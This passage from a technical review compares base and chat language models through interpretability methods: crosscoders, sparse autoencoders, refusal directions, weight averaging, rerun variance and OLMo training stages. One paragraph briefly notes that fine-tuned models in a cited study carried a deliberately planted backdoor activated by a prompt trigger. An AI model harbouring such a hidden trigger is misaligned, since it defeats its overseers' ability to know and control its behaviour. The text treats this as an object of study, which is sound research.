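$$f_i^{m} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^{m} \cdot h), \qquad m \in \{\text{shared}, \text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

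Each model's reconstruction uses the shared activation plus its own:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right) d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right) d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

In the example with 150 texts, the shared activation can cover the 100 texts and the chat activation the other 50, with the same decoder vectors for both. But the equations don't require $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ to represent the same concept. Only the shared activation links them, so if it never fires, the two halves are unrelated. A penalty weight $\eta$ greater than 1 encourages the crosscoder to use the shared activation where both models have the concept, instead of activating both halves.

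The researchers trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 such groups on Gemma 2 2B, using 250 million tokens of Pile text and chatbot conversations. They measured how new a concept's use was in the chat model by dividing how often its chat activation fired by how often its shared activation fired. In one group with a fairly high ratio, about 0.2, the chat activation fired when the assistant refused. On Pile text, the group's base activation fired on refusals in question-and-answer exchanges and replies to requests. In a second refusal group, the base activation fired on legal and medical disclaimers. The chat model's way of refusing may therefore combine several kinds of reluctance that the base model learned from the web.

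This is more informative than a list of chat-only latents, but it comes from a few examples in an unfinished project. The penalty also favors reuse, and a larger $\eta$ increases the incentive to put unrelated concepts in the same group. The researchers found no concept that was entirely new in the chat model, since the shared activation always fired more often than the chat one. However, they had only tried $\eta = 2$ and thought that a smaller value might reveal some.

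### Shared latents with different directions

Some differences don't fit any of the four cases neatly. For example, a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet have directions that don't match those in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these latents represent old concepts used in a new way, but did not investigate further.

Other explanations are possible. In a separate experiment on the layers of a single model, the same team found that a feature's direction often drifts from layer to layer while the feature stays active on the same texts. MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, seem to pass on many features in a different direction. Fine-tuning might also change a concept's direction without changing what the concept does, if the later layers adapt. Or the crosscoder may have merged two concepts that are active on the same texts. Adding each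 decoder vector to its own model and comparing the effects would help distinguish these explanations.

### Following base-model features into the chat model

Lindsey and colleagues also suggested running a base model's SAE on both models with the same prompt and looking for latents active in only one. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, took this approach with six model pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on the base models at three depths and argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active.

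The type of text mattered more than the model. Moving from web text to conversations raised the base model's unexplained variance by about five percentage points, and switching to the chat model added two or three more. The Qwen SAEs barely got worse, which the team attributes to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

The two models' activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9) on about 13% to 17% of tokens in the typical model. On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. So even where the activations diverge, the base SAE can describe the chat model using latents it already has, but different ones from those active in the base model.

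The base SAE may not describe the chat model well enough to rule out new directions. On these tokens, its squared error was 30% to 70% as large as the squared difference between the two models. New directions could be part of this error, and the SAE could also have approximated some of them with combinations of old latents.

### Base models refuse too

Base models sometimes refuse harmful prompts, although Galichin and colleagues describe refusal as absent in them. Refusal is a good test of novelty because it seems like an obvious product of chat training. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) reports that eight Llama and Qwen base models refused between 2% and 35% of 100 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% in a test reported in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025). Both teams identified refusals by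 keywords, so these figures are rough.

Some of these refusals could come from chat-like pretraining data. The largest Qwen base model refused 35% of the prompts, compared with 12% for the largest Llama. If a developer included assistant conversations in pretraining, a feature can be "old", meaning the released base model already has it, and still come from those conversations.

In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. Researchers usually find it by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. According to Du and colleagues, Kissane's team showed in 2024 that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. The base model's later layers can therefore already turn this direction into a refusal. This doesn't show that the base model ever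 uses the direction on its own, because the researchers supplied it.

Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer, from base to chat. When they added the base model's own refusal direction to Llama 3.1 8B, it refused 59% of harmless prompts, up from 1%. The same vector made the SFT version of Tülu 3 refuse 85% but Meta's chat model only 8%. Because the vector is the same each time, the models must respond to it differently. That could be a new effect in the later layers, though the activations to which the researchers added the vector differed too. (Tülu 3 is not an earlier stage of Meta's chat model, so these figures don't show a direction losing its effect as training goes on.)

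Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The base model's direction also had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. On its own, that would be weak evidence of a new mechanism, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions and finds that geometrically distinct ones have similar effects on behavior. Llama's base model also rarely refused, so its direction may reflect whether a request is harmful more than whether the model is about to refuse.

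Galichin and colleagues tried to build the chat model's refusal direction from old features. In Gemma 2 2B, they took the 64 base-SAE latents that responded most to harmful prompts in the chat model. The best combination of their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the actual refusal direction and influenced the chat model's refusals. When they chose latents the same way from the base model's activations, the best combination had a similarity of only 0.34 and much less influence. The two sets shared only five latents.

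The team takes this as evidence that chat training made old features active in new contexts. That fits the results, but a cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for only $0.51^2 \approx 26\%$ of the direction's squared length. The rest could be new or could consist of old features that the SAE or the selection missed. The two models also received the prompts in different formats, which may explain part of the small overlap.

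### Neurons, facts and truth

Researchers can compare the two models' MLP neurons without training a dictionary. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they can check separately whether fine-tuning changed when the neuron is active and whether it changed the vector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its base version and find that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. Their fine-tuned models had narrow, deliberately trained quirks, such as a backdoor activated by a trigger in the prompt.

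Herring and colleagues looked for the neurons whose activations differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, over 80% of the top 200 were in the last three layers, in both the base and the chat model. Changing the activations of such neurons controlled refusal in the chat models, but they report that it mostly changed the topic or wording in the base models. They conclude that fine-tuning gave an existing structure a new function.

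This may not be a new effect, because only 17 of the 200 neurons were the same in the two Llama models, and 28 of 200 in Qwen2.5 3B. We also can't learn much about refusal from the layers, because the neurons for naming capitals and for subject–verb agreement were concentrated in the same late layers. In the largest Qwen base model, the intervention did reduce refusals, from 35% to 21%.

The low overlap is compatible with the reuse that Shone and Dunlap found. If every neuron kept adding the same vector and chat training only changed which neurons respond to harmful prompts, the overlap could be low even with complete reuse.

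Du and colleagues found that base and chat models differ less in how they represent facts and truth than in how they represent refusal. To locate factual knowledge, they gave a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced one activation at a time with the activation from a matching true statement. The layers and tokens where this pushed the answer toward "TRUE" were almost the same in Llama's base and chat models, with correlations of at least 0.98. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the chat model too, but activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones.

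A direction that separates true from false statements transferred almost perfectly from the base model to the chat model. On the chat model's activations, classifiers trained on the base model recognized true statements within four percentage points of classifiers trained on the chat model itself. Adding the base model's direction also changed the chat model's answers about as well as adding the chat model's own. So chat training can leave a feature nearly unchanged when there is little reason to alter it, even though refusal changes a lot in the same pair of models.

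Other studies also suggest that fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. Minder and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Prakash and colleagues, on how models track entities in a text, as evidence that fine-tuning enhances existing circuits. Galichin and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues, who found a direction in a base model that fine-tuning for reasoning amplifies and that leads the model to backtrack and reconsider.

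### Reasons not to generalize

Minder and colleagues consider the evidence for reuse inconclusive. One problem is that a search based on the base model tends to find reuse whether or not it occurred. A base SAE can only describe chat activations in terms of old features. Subtracting the average activations on two sets of prompts nearly always gives some direction, and among tens of thousands of latents, one will usually be fairly similar to any given vector. A useful control would be to search a base model for features of an unrelated chat model. If that search were just as successful, the matches would be little evidence of what chat training reused.

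Narrow fine-tunes are another weak basis for conclusions about chat models. Researchers found that narrow fine-tuning leaves conspicuous traces of its objective in the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They suspect overfitting, since mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. They also warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat training. Shone and Dunlap's result may therefore not hold for full post-training, which has several stages and a wide range of data.

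Long RL runs could also produce more new mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that when fine-tuning takes a larger share of the compute, crosscoders, which describe differences as model-specific features, are more suitable and an SAE trained on the base model is less suitable. The chat models that Du, Galichin and Herring's teams studied all came out in 2024 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to models trained with much more RL.

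### Which existence claims two endpoints can settle

A researcher can show that the base model already has a capability or feature without intermediate checkpoints, because one good example is enough. If the base model refuses a harmful request, it is capable of refusing. If it refuses after someone adds the chat model's refusal direction, its later layers already respond to that direction. If a direction is active on refusals in web text, the base model uses it without intervention. To conclude that the feature was present when chat training began, the researcher only has to know that the chat model was trained from this base model.

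Showing that the base model lacks something is much harder. A chat-specific latent shows that the base model has little activation along one direction, at one layer, on the texts that activate the latent. To argue that the feature is new, a researcher would also need to search other texts and layers, use prompts in a format that suits the base model, and look for the same concept in other directions. Each search that fails to find the concept in the base model makes it more likely that the feature is new, but doesn't prove it.

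Researchers can directly measure changes in strength or effect for a particular vector and set of prompts, as in the comparison of Llama and Tülu 3. But finding similar features in both models doesn't show that one developed from the other. The old feature could have weakened during chat training and a similar one could have formed later, and the two released models would look the same as if the old feature had persisted.

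## What produced the difference between the two models

To attribute a difference to chat training, a researcher has to know how the developer turned the base model into the chat model, and whether the same training would produce the difference again. The technical reports for Llama, Gemma and Qwen describe part of this process. Some chat models are averages of several runs, some learned from larger models, and one family of base models had already been trained on text written by a chat model. A released pair can't show whether the difference would recur, because it is a single run. When researchers repeated a small fine-tune themselves, the distance between two runs of the same recipe was more than half their distance from the base model.

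### From base to chat in Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The table summarizes the post-training described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, *Gemma 2* (2024), the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Chat models | Steps after the base model | What other models contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Six rounds of SFT and DPO, with weight averaging at each stage | Chat models from earlier rounds wrote answers for later ones |
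| Gemma 2 | SFT, distillation, RL from human preferences, weight averaging | A larger teacher wrote most of the SFT answers |
| Gemma 3 | Distillation, then RL with methods that average weights | A large instruction-tuned teacher |
| Qwen2.5 | SFT on over a million examples, DPO, then RL | Language models wrote and checked many of the examples |
| Small Qwen3 models | Two phases of distillation | Larger Qwen3 models |

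Meta's procedure, which it describes mainly for the 405B model, repeats over six rounds. In each round, the latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best one for SFT. DPO then trained the model mostly on the newest human comparisons. Meta describes SFT as fine-tuning the pretrained model, which suggests that every round started again from the base. If so, the final chat model inherited no weights from the first five rounds, only text that their models had generated. A feature could then have formed in round two and reached the released model through training examples alone.

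Gemma 2 2B, the model behind most of the crosscoder results, had a larger teacher both before and after the point where the base model was released. Google trained the 2B and 9B base models by distillation instead of ordinary next-token prediction. For each context $x_c$, the student's probabilities $P_S$ had to match the teacher's probabilities $P_T$:

$$\min_{P_S} \sum_x -P_T(x \mid x_c)\, \ln P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

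The student thus learns the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, not just which token came next in the text. For the chat model, Google ran SFT mostly on answers generated by a larger model. It also distilled from the teacher on text the student had generated. Google then ran RL with a reward model about ten times the size of the chat model.

The small Qwen3 models learned in a similar way. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which reuses the method for a multimodal model, the student first trains on teacher models' answers. It then generates its own answers, and training minimizes the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of a larger Qwen3 model.

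A chat model trained with distillation still gets its weights from the base model, but the cause of a difference between the two is harder to identify. Gemma 2 2B's chat model has a latent that responds when the user states something false. It could have formed because the SFT answers corrected such statements, because the teacher gave corrections a high probability, or because the reward model preferred them. Comparing the released models wouldn't show which of these happened. Running SFT and RL on the same base model without that teacher might not produce the latent.

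Technical reports sometimes suggest where a difference came from. Google included data that encouraged Gemma 2 to hedge and refuse, to reduce made-up answers, and removed examples in which the model misidentified itself. Minder and colleagues describe one chat-only latent that responds to requests for information the model lacks and another that responds most strongly to questions about Gemma itself. These topics match Google's data choices, but the match is weak evidence that those choices produced the latents, and it doesn't show at which stage either latent formed.

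### Why an averaged model may lie on no training path

Meta averaged models from experiments with different data or settings at each reward-model, SFT and DPO stage. Google averaged Gemma 2 models from runs with different settings. If $n$ runs start from the base weights $\theta_0$ and end at $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(n)}$, their average differs from the base by

$$\bar{\theta} - \theta_0 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\theta^{(i)} - \theta_0\right)$$

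This difference is worth studying, but it averages $n$ separate updates, and probably none of the runs ever passed through $\bar{\theta}$. A weight that rose by 1 in one of four runs and stayed the same in the others is 0.25 higher in the average. In the released model, it looks the same as a weight that rose by 0.25 in all four.

Averaging weights also doesn't average what the models do, because a network multiplies weights from different layers together. For example, a network with two weights might turn an input $x$ into $a \cdot b \cdot x$. If one run ends with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and the other with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, both networks output zero for every input. Their average has $a = b = 1$ and outputs $x$, so it has a working mechanism that neither run had. Averaging can also remove a mechanism that both runs had. Networks with $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$ both output $x$, but their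 average outputs zero.

Such drastic cases are probably rare, since fine-tuning runs from the same base presumably stay much closer together than these toy networks, and Google averaged models because it improved their performance. Still, if a researcher finds a mechanism in an averaged chat model and asks when it formed during training, there may be several answers, one for each run, or none.

The Llama 3 base model is also an average. Meta averaged checkpoints from the last 40 million tokens of pretraining, while it lowered the learning rate to zero. These checkpoints come from one run and should be close together, so the averaging matters less for comparisons with the chat model.

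### Base models that learned from chat models

The Qwen2.5 base model only partly shows what the model was like before it learned to be an assistant, because earlier chat models helped produce its pretraining data. The 18 trillion tokens include synthetic text, particularly on math, code and general knowledge, that Alibaba generated with the chat model Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a math model of the same size. This text may not have looked like conversations. Qwen2 chat models also scored the quality of other pretraining text and sorted it by topic, so that Alibaba could use less text on some topics and more on others.

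If the base model was pretrained on text from older chat models, comparing it with its chat model probably understates how much learning from assistants mattered. Suppose a concept reaches strength 1.0 in the chat model, but pretraining on that text had already brought it to 0.6. The comparison shows an increase of 0.4 in an existing feature. If the base model had been trained only on text by people, the comparison might have shown a new feature.

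It also makes model families hard to compare. For example, if base SAEs transfer better in one family than in another, the first family's chat training may have changed the model less, or more of the change may have happened before the base model's release.

### Checking whether the base model already had it

Some supposed effects of training are properties of the base model. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) give an example from RL in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B themselves on a benchmark that tests whether the model calls software functions correctly, then compared the results with the base model using Qwen-Scope's SAEs for it.

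Their measurements use a co-activation graph, which connects latents at layer 14 with latents at layer 22. The strength of the connection between latents $i$ and $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} f_i(x)\, g_j(x)$$

Here $X$ is a set of 500 texts from the Pile, and $f_i(x)$ and $g_j(x)$ are the two latents' activations at the last token of text $x$. Only the 2,000 largest products for each text count. The graph's edges are the 10,000 strongest connections. An edge means that two latents tend to be strongly active together, not that one affects the other.

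In the graph of a model trained with RL, the top 1% of active layer-22 latents received 42.9% of the total weight, almost the same as the 42.7% in the base model's graph. Of the 32 latents with the most incoming weight, 31 were the same in both. When the researchers shuffled the weights among the edges of the base model's graph, the top 1% received only about 33%. Someone who had only the RL model might mistakenly conclude that RL had concentrated activity on a few hubs.

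Chen and colleagues call this comparison a matched-base control. They measure the base model with the same SAE and texts as the chat model, and attribute only the difference to training. On Gemma 2 2B, the base model was already highly concentrated. The top 1% share was about 6 percentage points higher in the chat model, but part of this difference may come from running the chat model on plain text without its template.

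Even with the control, the choice of measure can change the result. An earlier draft of the paper reported that concentration rises from 51% to 84% as models get larger, but the two figures came from different model families and used different definitions of "the top 1%". Measured the same way, the share was lower in Qwen3-8B (35%) than in Qwen3-1.7B (43%). The team also dropped the number of active latents as a measure of change in Qwen, because Qwen-Scope's SAEs always activate exactly 50 latents per token.

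Anyone with a base model and its chat model can run a matched-base control, which is an advantage over studying the chat model alone. The control shows whether the property changed between the two models, but not whether another run of the same training would have changed it.

### How far apart two runs of the same training land

To measure this, Chen and colleagues trained several models from the same base with the same recipe and different random seeds. They compared the graphs by displacement, the share of edges in either graph that the two don't have in common:

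$$D(M, M') = 1 - \frac{|E(M) \cap E(M')|}{|E(M) \cup E(M')|}$$

where $E(M)$ is the set of 10,000 edges for model $M$. If $x$ edges have been replaced, $D = 2x / (10{,}000 + x)$, so a displacement of 0.06 means about 300 new edges.

SFT used 900 examples, 29 training steps and LoRA, which added weights equal to 0.37% of the model. The seed determined the initial values of the added weights and the order of the examples. SFT moved the graph 0.057 to 0.061 from the base, and two SFT runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. So a second run of the same training would also have replaced about 300 edges, but its graph would have differed from the first run's by almost 200 edges.

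The table shows the results for all the recipes. The last column gives the number of runs that were further from the base model than any two runs were from each other.

| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs beyond the rerun spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
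| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RL | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The SFT result is convincing evidence that the training changed something consistently. The team preregistered the Llama experiment, which used a different model and SAE family. Even the nearest of its four runs was 1.7 times as far from the base as the two most distant reruns were from each other. On Qwen, the result also held when the researchers compared layer-22 activations directly, without an SAE.

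The result also held when SFT updated all the weights. These runs moved 0.308 to 0.319 from the base, and the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart. That rerun spread was about three times as wide as with LoRA, on the same base model, data and number of steps, so a spread measured for one training recipe is a poor guide to the spread for another.

The DPO result is ambiguous. The distances from the base are at the edge of the rerun spread, so small variations decide whether a run counts as beyond it. The distance also barely grew between 12 and 60 steps, and none of four further runs, each with the training data shuffled differently, was beyond the spread. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved the graph more than any of the four DPO runs. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate them completely by distance, so this would happen by chance at most once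 in 35 times. However, DPO also used a tenth of SFT's learning rate, which by itself would tend to make the change smaller.

Chen and colleagues first thought that DPO's effect became clearer with more training, because none of the 4 runs were beyond the spread at 12 steps, 2 were at 29 steps, and all 4 were at 60. They then found that they had computed the base model's graph on one type of GPU and most of the others on another. Rebuilding the same model's graph on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.03 to 0.037, about as far as retraining the model with a new seed. When all the graphs came from one type of GPU, the pattern disappeared, and they withdrew the claim. Other comparisons that count features near a cutoff could have the same problem, and in most of them it would go unnoticed.

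The RL runs used GRPO, a method that rewards each answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. None of the five runs produced a displacement beyond the rerun spread, even though accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks rose from 53% to about 89%. The researchers don't conclude that RL changed behavior without changing the internals, because they measured accuracy on function calls and displacement on general text. When they built the graphs from function-calling prompts instead, the rerun spread became so wide that they could not detect SFT either.

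Training may also have had a consistent effect even if the distance is within the rerun spread. Suppose every run replaces the same 80 edges and another 80 that differ from run to run. Each run is then 160 edges from the base, and any two runs are also 160 edges apart, because each has 80 changes that the other lacks. Half of each run's changes are repeatable, but the test doesn't detect them. Chen and colleagues therefore treat such results as non-detections, not as evidence that training had no consistent effect.

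### What four reruns can certify

SFT moved Qwen's graph 17.8 standard deviations further than the average distance between reruns, but with only four reruns, the strongest statistical guarantee is $p \leq 1/5$.

If SFT changes the graph no more than a rerun does, the base model would be like a fifth run, and the five models would be interchangeable. A model is the odd one out if it is further from each of the others than any two of the others are from each other. At most one model can be the odd one out. If A and B both were, then for a third model C, the distance from A to C would be both greater and smaller than the distance from B to C. Since the five interchangeable models would each have the same chance of being the odd one out, the chance that the base model is the odd one out would be at most 1 in 5.

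The size of the gap doesn't appear in this argument. With $k$ reruns, the bound is

$$p \leq \frac{1}{k+1}$$

however far the base is from the rest. Counting pairs instead of runs doesn't help either. Four runs give six distances, but these aren't six independent measurements, because each run appears in three of them. The 17.8 is a useful description of how large the effect is compared with the spread, but nobody should convert it into a probability. To reach $p \leq 0.05$, researchers need at least 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and all 20 were beyond the spread, which gives $p \leq 1/21$.

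The assumption is somewhat artificial because every run starts from the base, so the base is not really like another run. The size of the gap and the result on Llama also make the evidence for an SFT effect stronger than the 1 in 5 figure alone. However, the bound means that a large gap cannot substitute for reruns.

A released base model and its chat model provide only one run, so researchers can't measure the distance between reruns. Even two runs would give at best $p \leq 1/3$. A researcher who measures 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B, or a displacement of any size, can't tell how much of it Google's recipe would produce every time and how much depends on the seed. The seed is an unlikely explanation for obvious changes in behavior, such as Gemma's refusal of harmful requests, because many developers' chat models refuse them too. But it could affect internal details, such as how many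 latents refusal uses and which ones. Finding the same detail in pairs from other developers can show that it isn't peculiar to one run, although a detail that appears in only one family could come from either the recipe or chance.

### Displacement without a changed mechanism

Even a repeatable change in the graph may not reflect a change in how the model computes its answers. Chen and colleagues tested this in two ways.

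The researchers first looked at the edges that SFT dropped but that the base and all the RL models kept. Most of the lost weight, 63%, had led to a single hub latent that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. The latents at the other end of these edges responded largely to boilerplate and function words, so SFT might have taught the model to pay less attention to boilerplate. But removing these latents' contributions raised the hub's activation by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model, so their influence had not weakened even though the edges had dropped out of the graph.

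The second test, which they had registered in advance, used 4,816 new texts. They took the layer-14 latents that had edges only in the SFT model's graph, $S$, and those that had edges only in the base model's graph, $B$. In each model, they replaced the contributions of one set with contributions from a different text and measured the effect $\Delta$ on the next-token probabilities as a KL divergence. If SFT had built a mechanism out of the latents in $S$, these should matter more in the SFT model than in the base, relative to those in $B$:

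$$I = [\Delta(\text{SFT}, S) - \Delta(\text{SFT}, B)] - [\Delta(\text{base}, S) - \Delta(\text{base}, B)] > 0$$

With 10,000 edges, replacing the latents in $S$ affected the SFT model 12 times as much, on average, as replacing similar random latents. But the latents in $S$ mattered in the base model too, and $I$ was slightly negative, at $-0.016$ with 10,000 edges and $-0.027$ with 5,000. With 2,000 edges, the latents in $B$ failed a preliminary check because they affected the base model less than random latents did. The researchers concluded that SFT had displaced the graph, and stopped describing the change as "rewiring".

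These experiments used much less training than a released chat model receives. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on over a million SFT examples for two epochs, before DPO and RL. Chen and colleagues used 900 examples of one task, and they acknowledge that the effect they found may be the kind of trace that narrow fine-tuning is known to leave. They also measured only the last token of short pieces of ordinary text, with no template tokens or conversations. Results could vary more or less between reruns of a full chat-training recipe, relative to the size of its effect, and these experiments don't provide a way to estimate that variation for Gemma or Llama.

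### Dictionaries also vary between runs

A crosscoder or SAE has a random seed of its own. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the matched vectors, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings paired the same two latents and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

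Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with 32,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Many of the unshared latents were still easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

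SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active per token. Larger dictionaries and more active latents also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK over L1 for comparing base and chat models, to avoid false chat-only latents, so the more accurate labels may come with a less repeatable dictionary. However, Paulo and Belrose tested ordinary SAEs, not crosscoders, and TopK is not quite the same as BatchTopK.

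Two SAEs can also have matching features because they were trained from the same initial values. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A separate study had found that features match well between SAEs for neighboring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed. Training SAEs on the base and chat models from the same initial values would probably create a similar bias toward agreement.

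Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by using one fixed set of base SAEs for every model. When they replaced the trained SAEs with random directions, they could still detect SFT against the spread of the RL runs. So their main result doesn't depend on which features a particular SAE learned.

Researchers can't repeat the chat training behind a public pair, but they can train several crosscoders on the pair with different seeds and give more weight to chat-only latents that keep appearing. The resulting list will still be incomplete. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Even a latent that appears in every crosscoder is a finding about one chat model, and it might not appear if the developer ran the training again.

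## The order in which mechanisms formed

Comparing a base model with its chat model doesn't show which mechanism formed first, even if a researcher knows exactly which mechanisms chat training built and that it would build them again. Public checkpoints show some of this order. In the OLMo family, for example, recall of information from the prompt improves mostly during SFT, while the ability to detect an injected concept appears only at DPO. But with one checkpoint per stage, researchers can only order changes that happened in different stages, and they can rarely show that one mechanism needed another.

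### Order, timing and dependence

Let $s_A(t)$ be the strength of mechanism A after training step $t$. One way to date A is to take the first step at which its strength reaches some threshold $c$:

$$t_A = \min\{t : s_A(t) \geq c\}$$

Timing is the value of $t_A$, given as a training step or a stage. Order is whether $t_A$ is smaller than $t_B$. Dependence is the stronger claim that B could form only after A, so training that never produced A would not have produced B either. A forming first doesn't show that B depends on it, because A may have formed first just because the training data had more examples of it.

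The order can also depend on the threshold. Suppose A has strengths of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 after three stages, and B has 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. A formed first if the threshold is 0.5, but B formed first if it is 0.8.

Suppose two features both have strength 0 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. Feature A detects harmful requests, and feature B makes the model refuse.

| | Base model | Midway | Chat model |
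|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 1 |
| Path 2 | A = 0, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 |

On path 1, the model can detect harm before it refuses anything. On path 2, it refuses many kinds of requests before it can distinguish the harmful ones. Models halfway along the two paths would behave very differently, but both paths have the same endpoints. Three features can form in six orders, and the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B can form in about $10^{228}$.

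If the base model already has A but not B, path 2 is impossible. However, it is hard to show that the base model lacks B.

The other is a known dependence. Suppose B works by multiplying A's strength by a weight $b$ in a later layer, so that it adds $o = b \cdot s_A$ to the output. For a training loss $L$, the gradient on that weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = s_A \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o}$$

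While A has strength zero, the gradient is also zero, so training can't build B. This also rules out path 2, but only if A was B's sole input throughout training. The chat model's circuit doesn't show whether it was. B may take its input from A in the finished model but have formed earlier, when it responded to certain keywords, and switched to A later.

### What changed at each stage in OLMo

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tests recall in the four released versions of OLMo 2 7B. Each prompt assigns tasks to several names, adds some distracting text and then asks for the task that belongs to one of the names. The base model failed on 194 of 400 prompts, the SFT model on 58, the DPO model on 49 and the final model on 48. Someone with only the first and last versions would see failures fall by three quarters, but couldn't tell that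 136 of the 146 corrected failures came with SFT. The drop of nine at DPO could easily be chance.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right task from the model's activations. Its accuracy was 0.787 in the base model and 0.953 after SFT, then leveled off. So the base model's activations already contained much of the information. Because the probe's accuracy and the model's answers improved in the same stage, comparing the four versions can't show whether better representations came before better answers. The researchers don't claim to know which stage formed the representation.

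In the smaller OLMo 2 1B, the refusal direction seems to have formed before refusal came to depend on it heavily. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) estimated a refusal direction for each released version and measured how strongly the refusal rate depends on it. The base model rarely refused, while the SFT model and all later versions refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts. The SFT model has a working refusal direction that points almost the same way as the final one, but its measured effect is much smaller than after DPO. This may be because the SFT model refuses partly through another mechanism, or because the later layers came to respond more strongly to the same direction.

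Labunets doesn't attribute the increase to DPO itself, because the stages also differ in data, objectives and training history. The base model's result is also weak evidence that it has no refusal direction, because the refusal rate of a model that hardly ever refuses can't fall much, whether or not it has one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an ability that appears only after SFT. The researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The score is how often the model reports one when a vector was added, minus how often it reports one when none was, in percentage points. A model that answers at random scores zero. The SFT version of OLMo 3.1 32B scored −11.5 and the DPO version scored +9.8.

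OLMo's base model apparently couldn't detect injections, which suggests that DPO did more than repair damage from SFT. The base model often reported injections that hadn't happened and didn't reliably distinguish them from real ones. Gemma 3 27B was similar, with a score of −2.7 for the base model and +38.2 for the chat model.

The researchers also tested dependence directly, which is rare. They trained OLMo further on 5,000 preference pairs, starting from either the SFT model or the base model.

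| Starting model | Further training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | none | −11.5 |
| SFT model | SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT model | DPO with randomly swapped preferences | +0.6 |
| SFT model | DPO | +14.4 |
| Base model | DPO | +8.4 |

DPO produced the detection ability even without SFT, so the ability doesn't depend on anything that only SFT supplies, although SFT may help. It seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse answers, since training on the better answers alone didn't produce it. Leaving out any one subject area, such as math or safety, made little difference.

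The result has two weak points. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data into midtraining, so a model that skipped SFT had probably seen instructions anyway. On Gemma's base model, DPO gave only +4.6 at best, and −4.9 with the setting that had worked best on OLMo.

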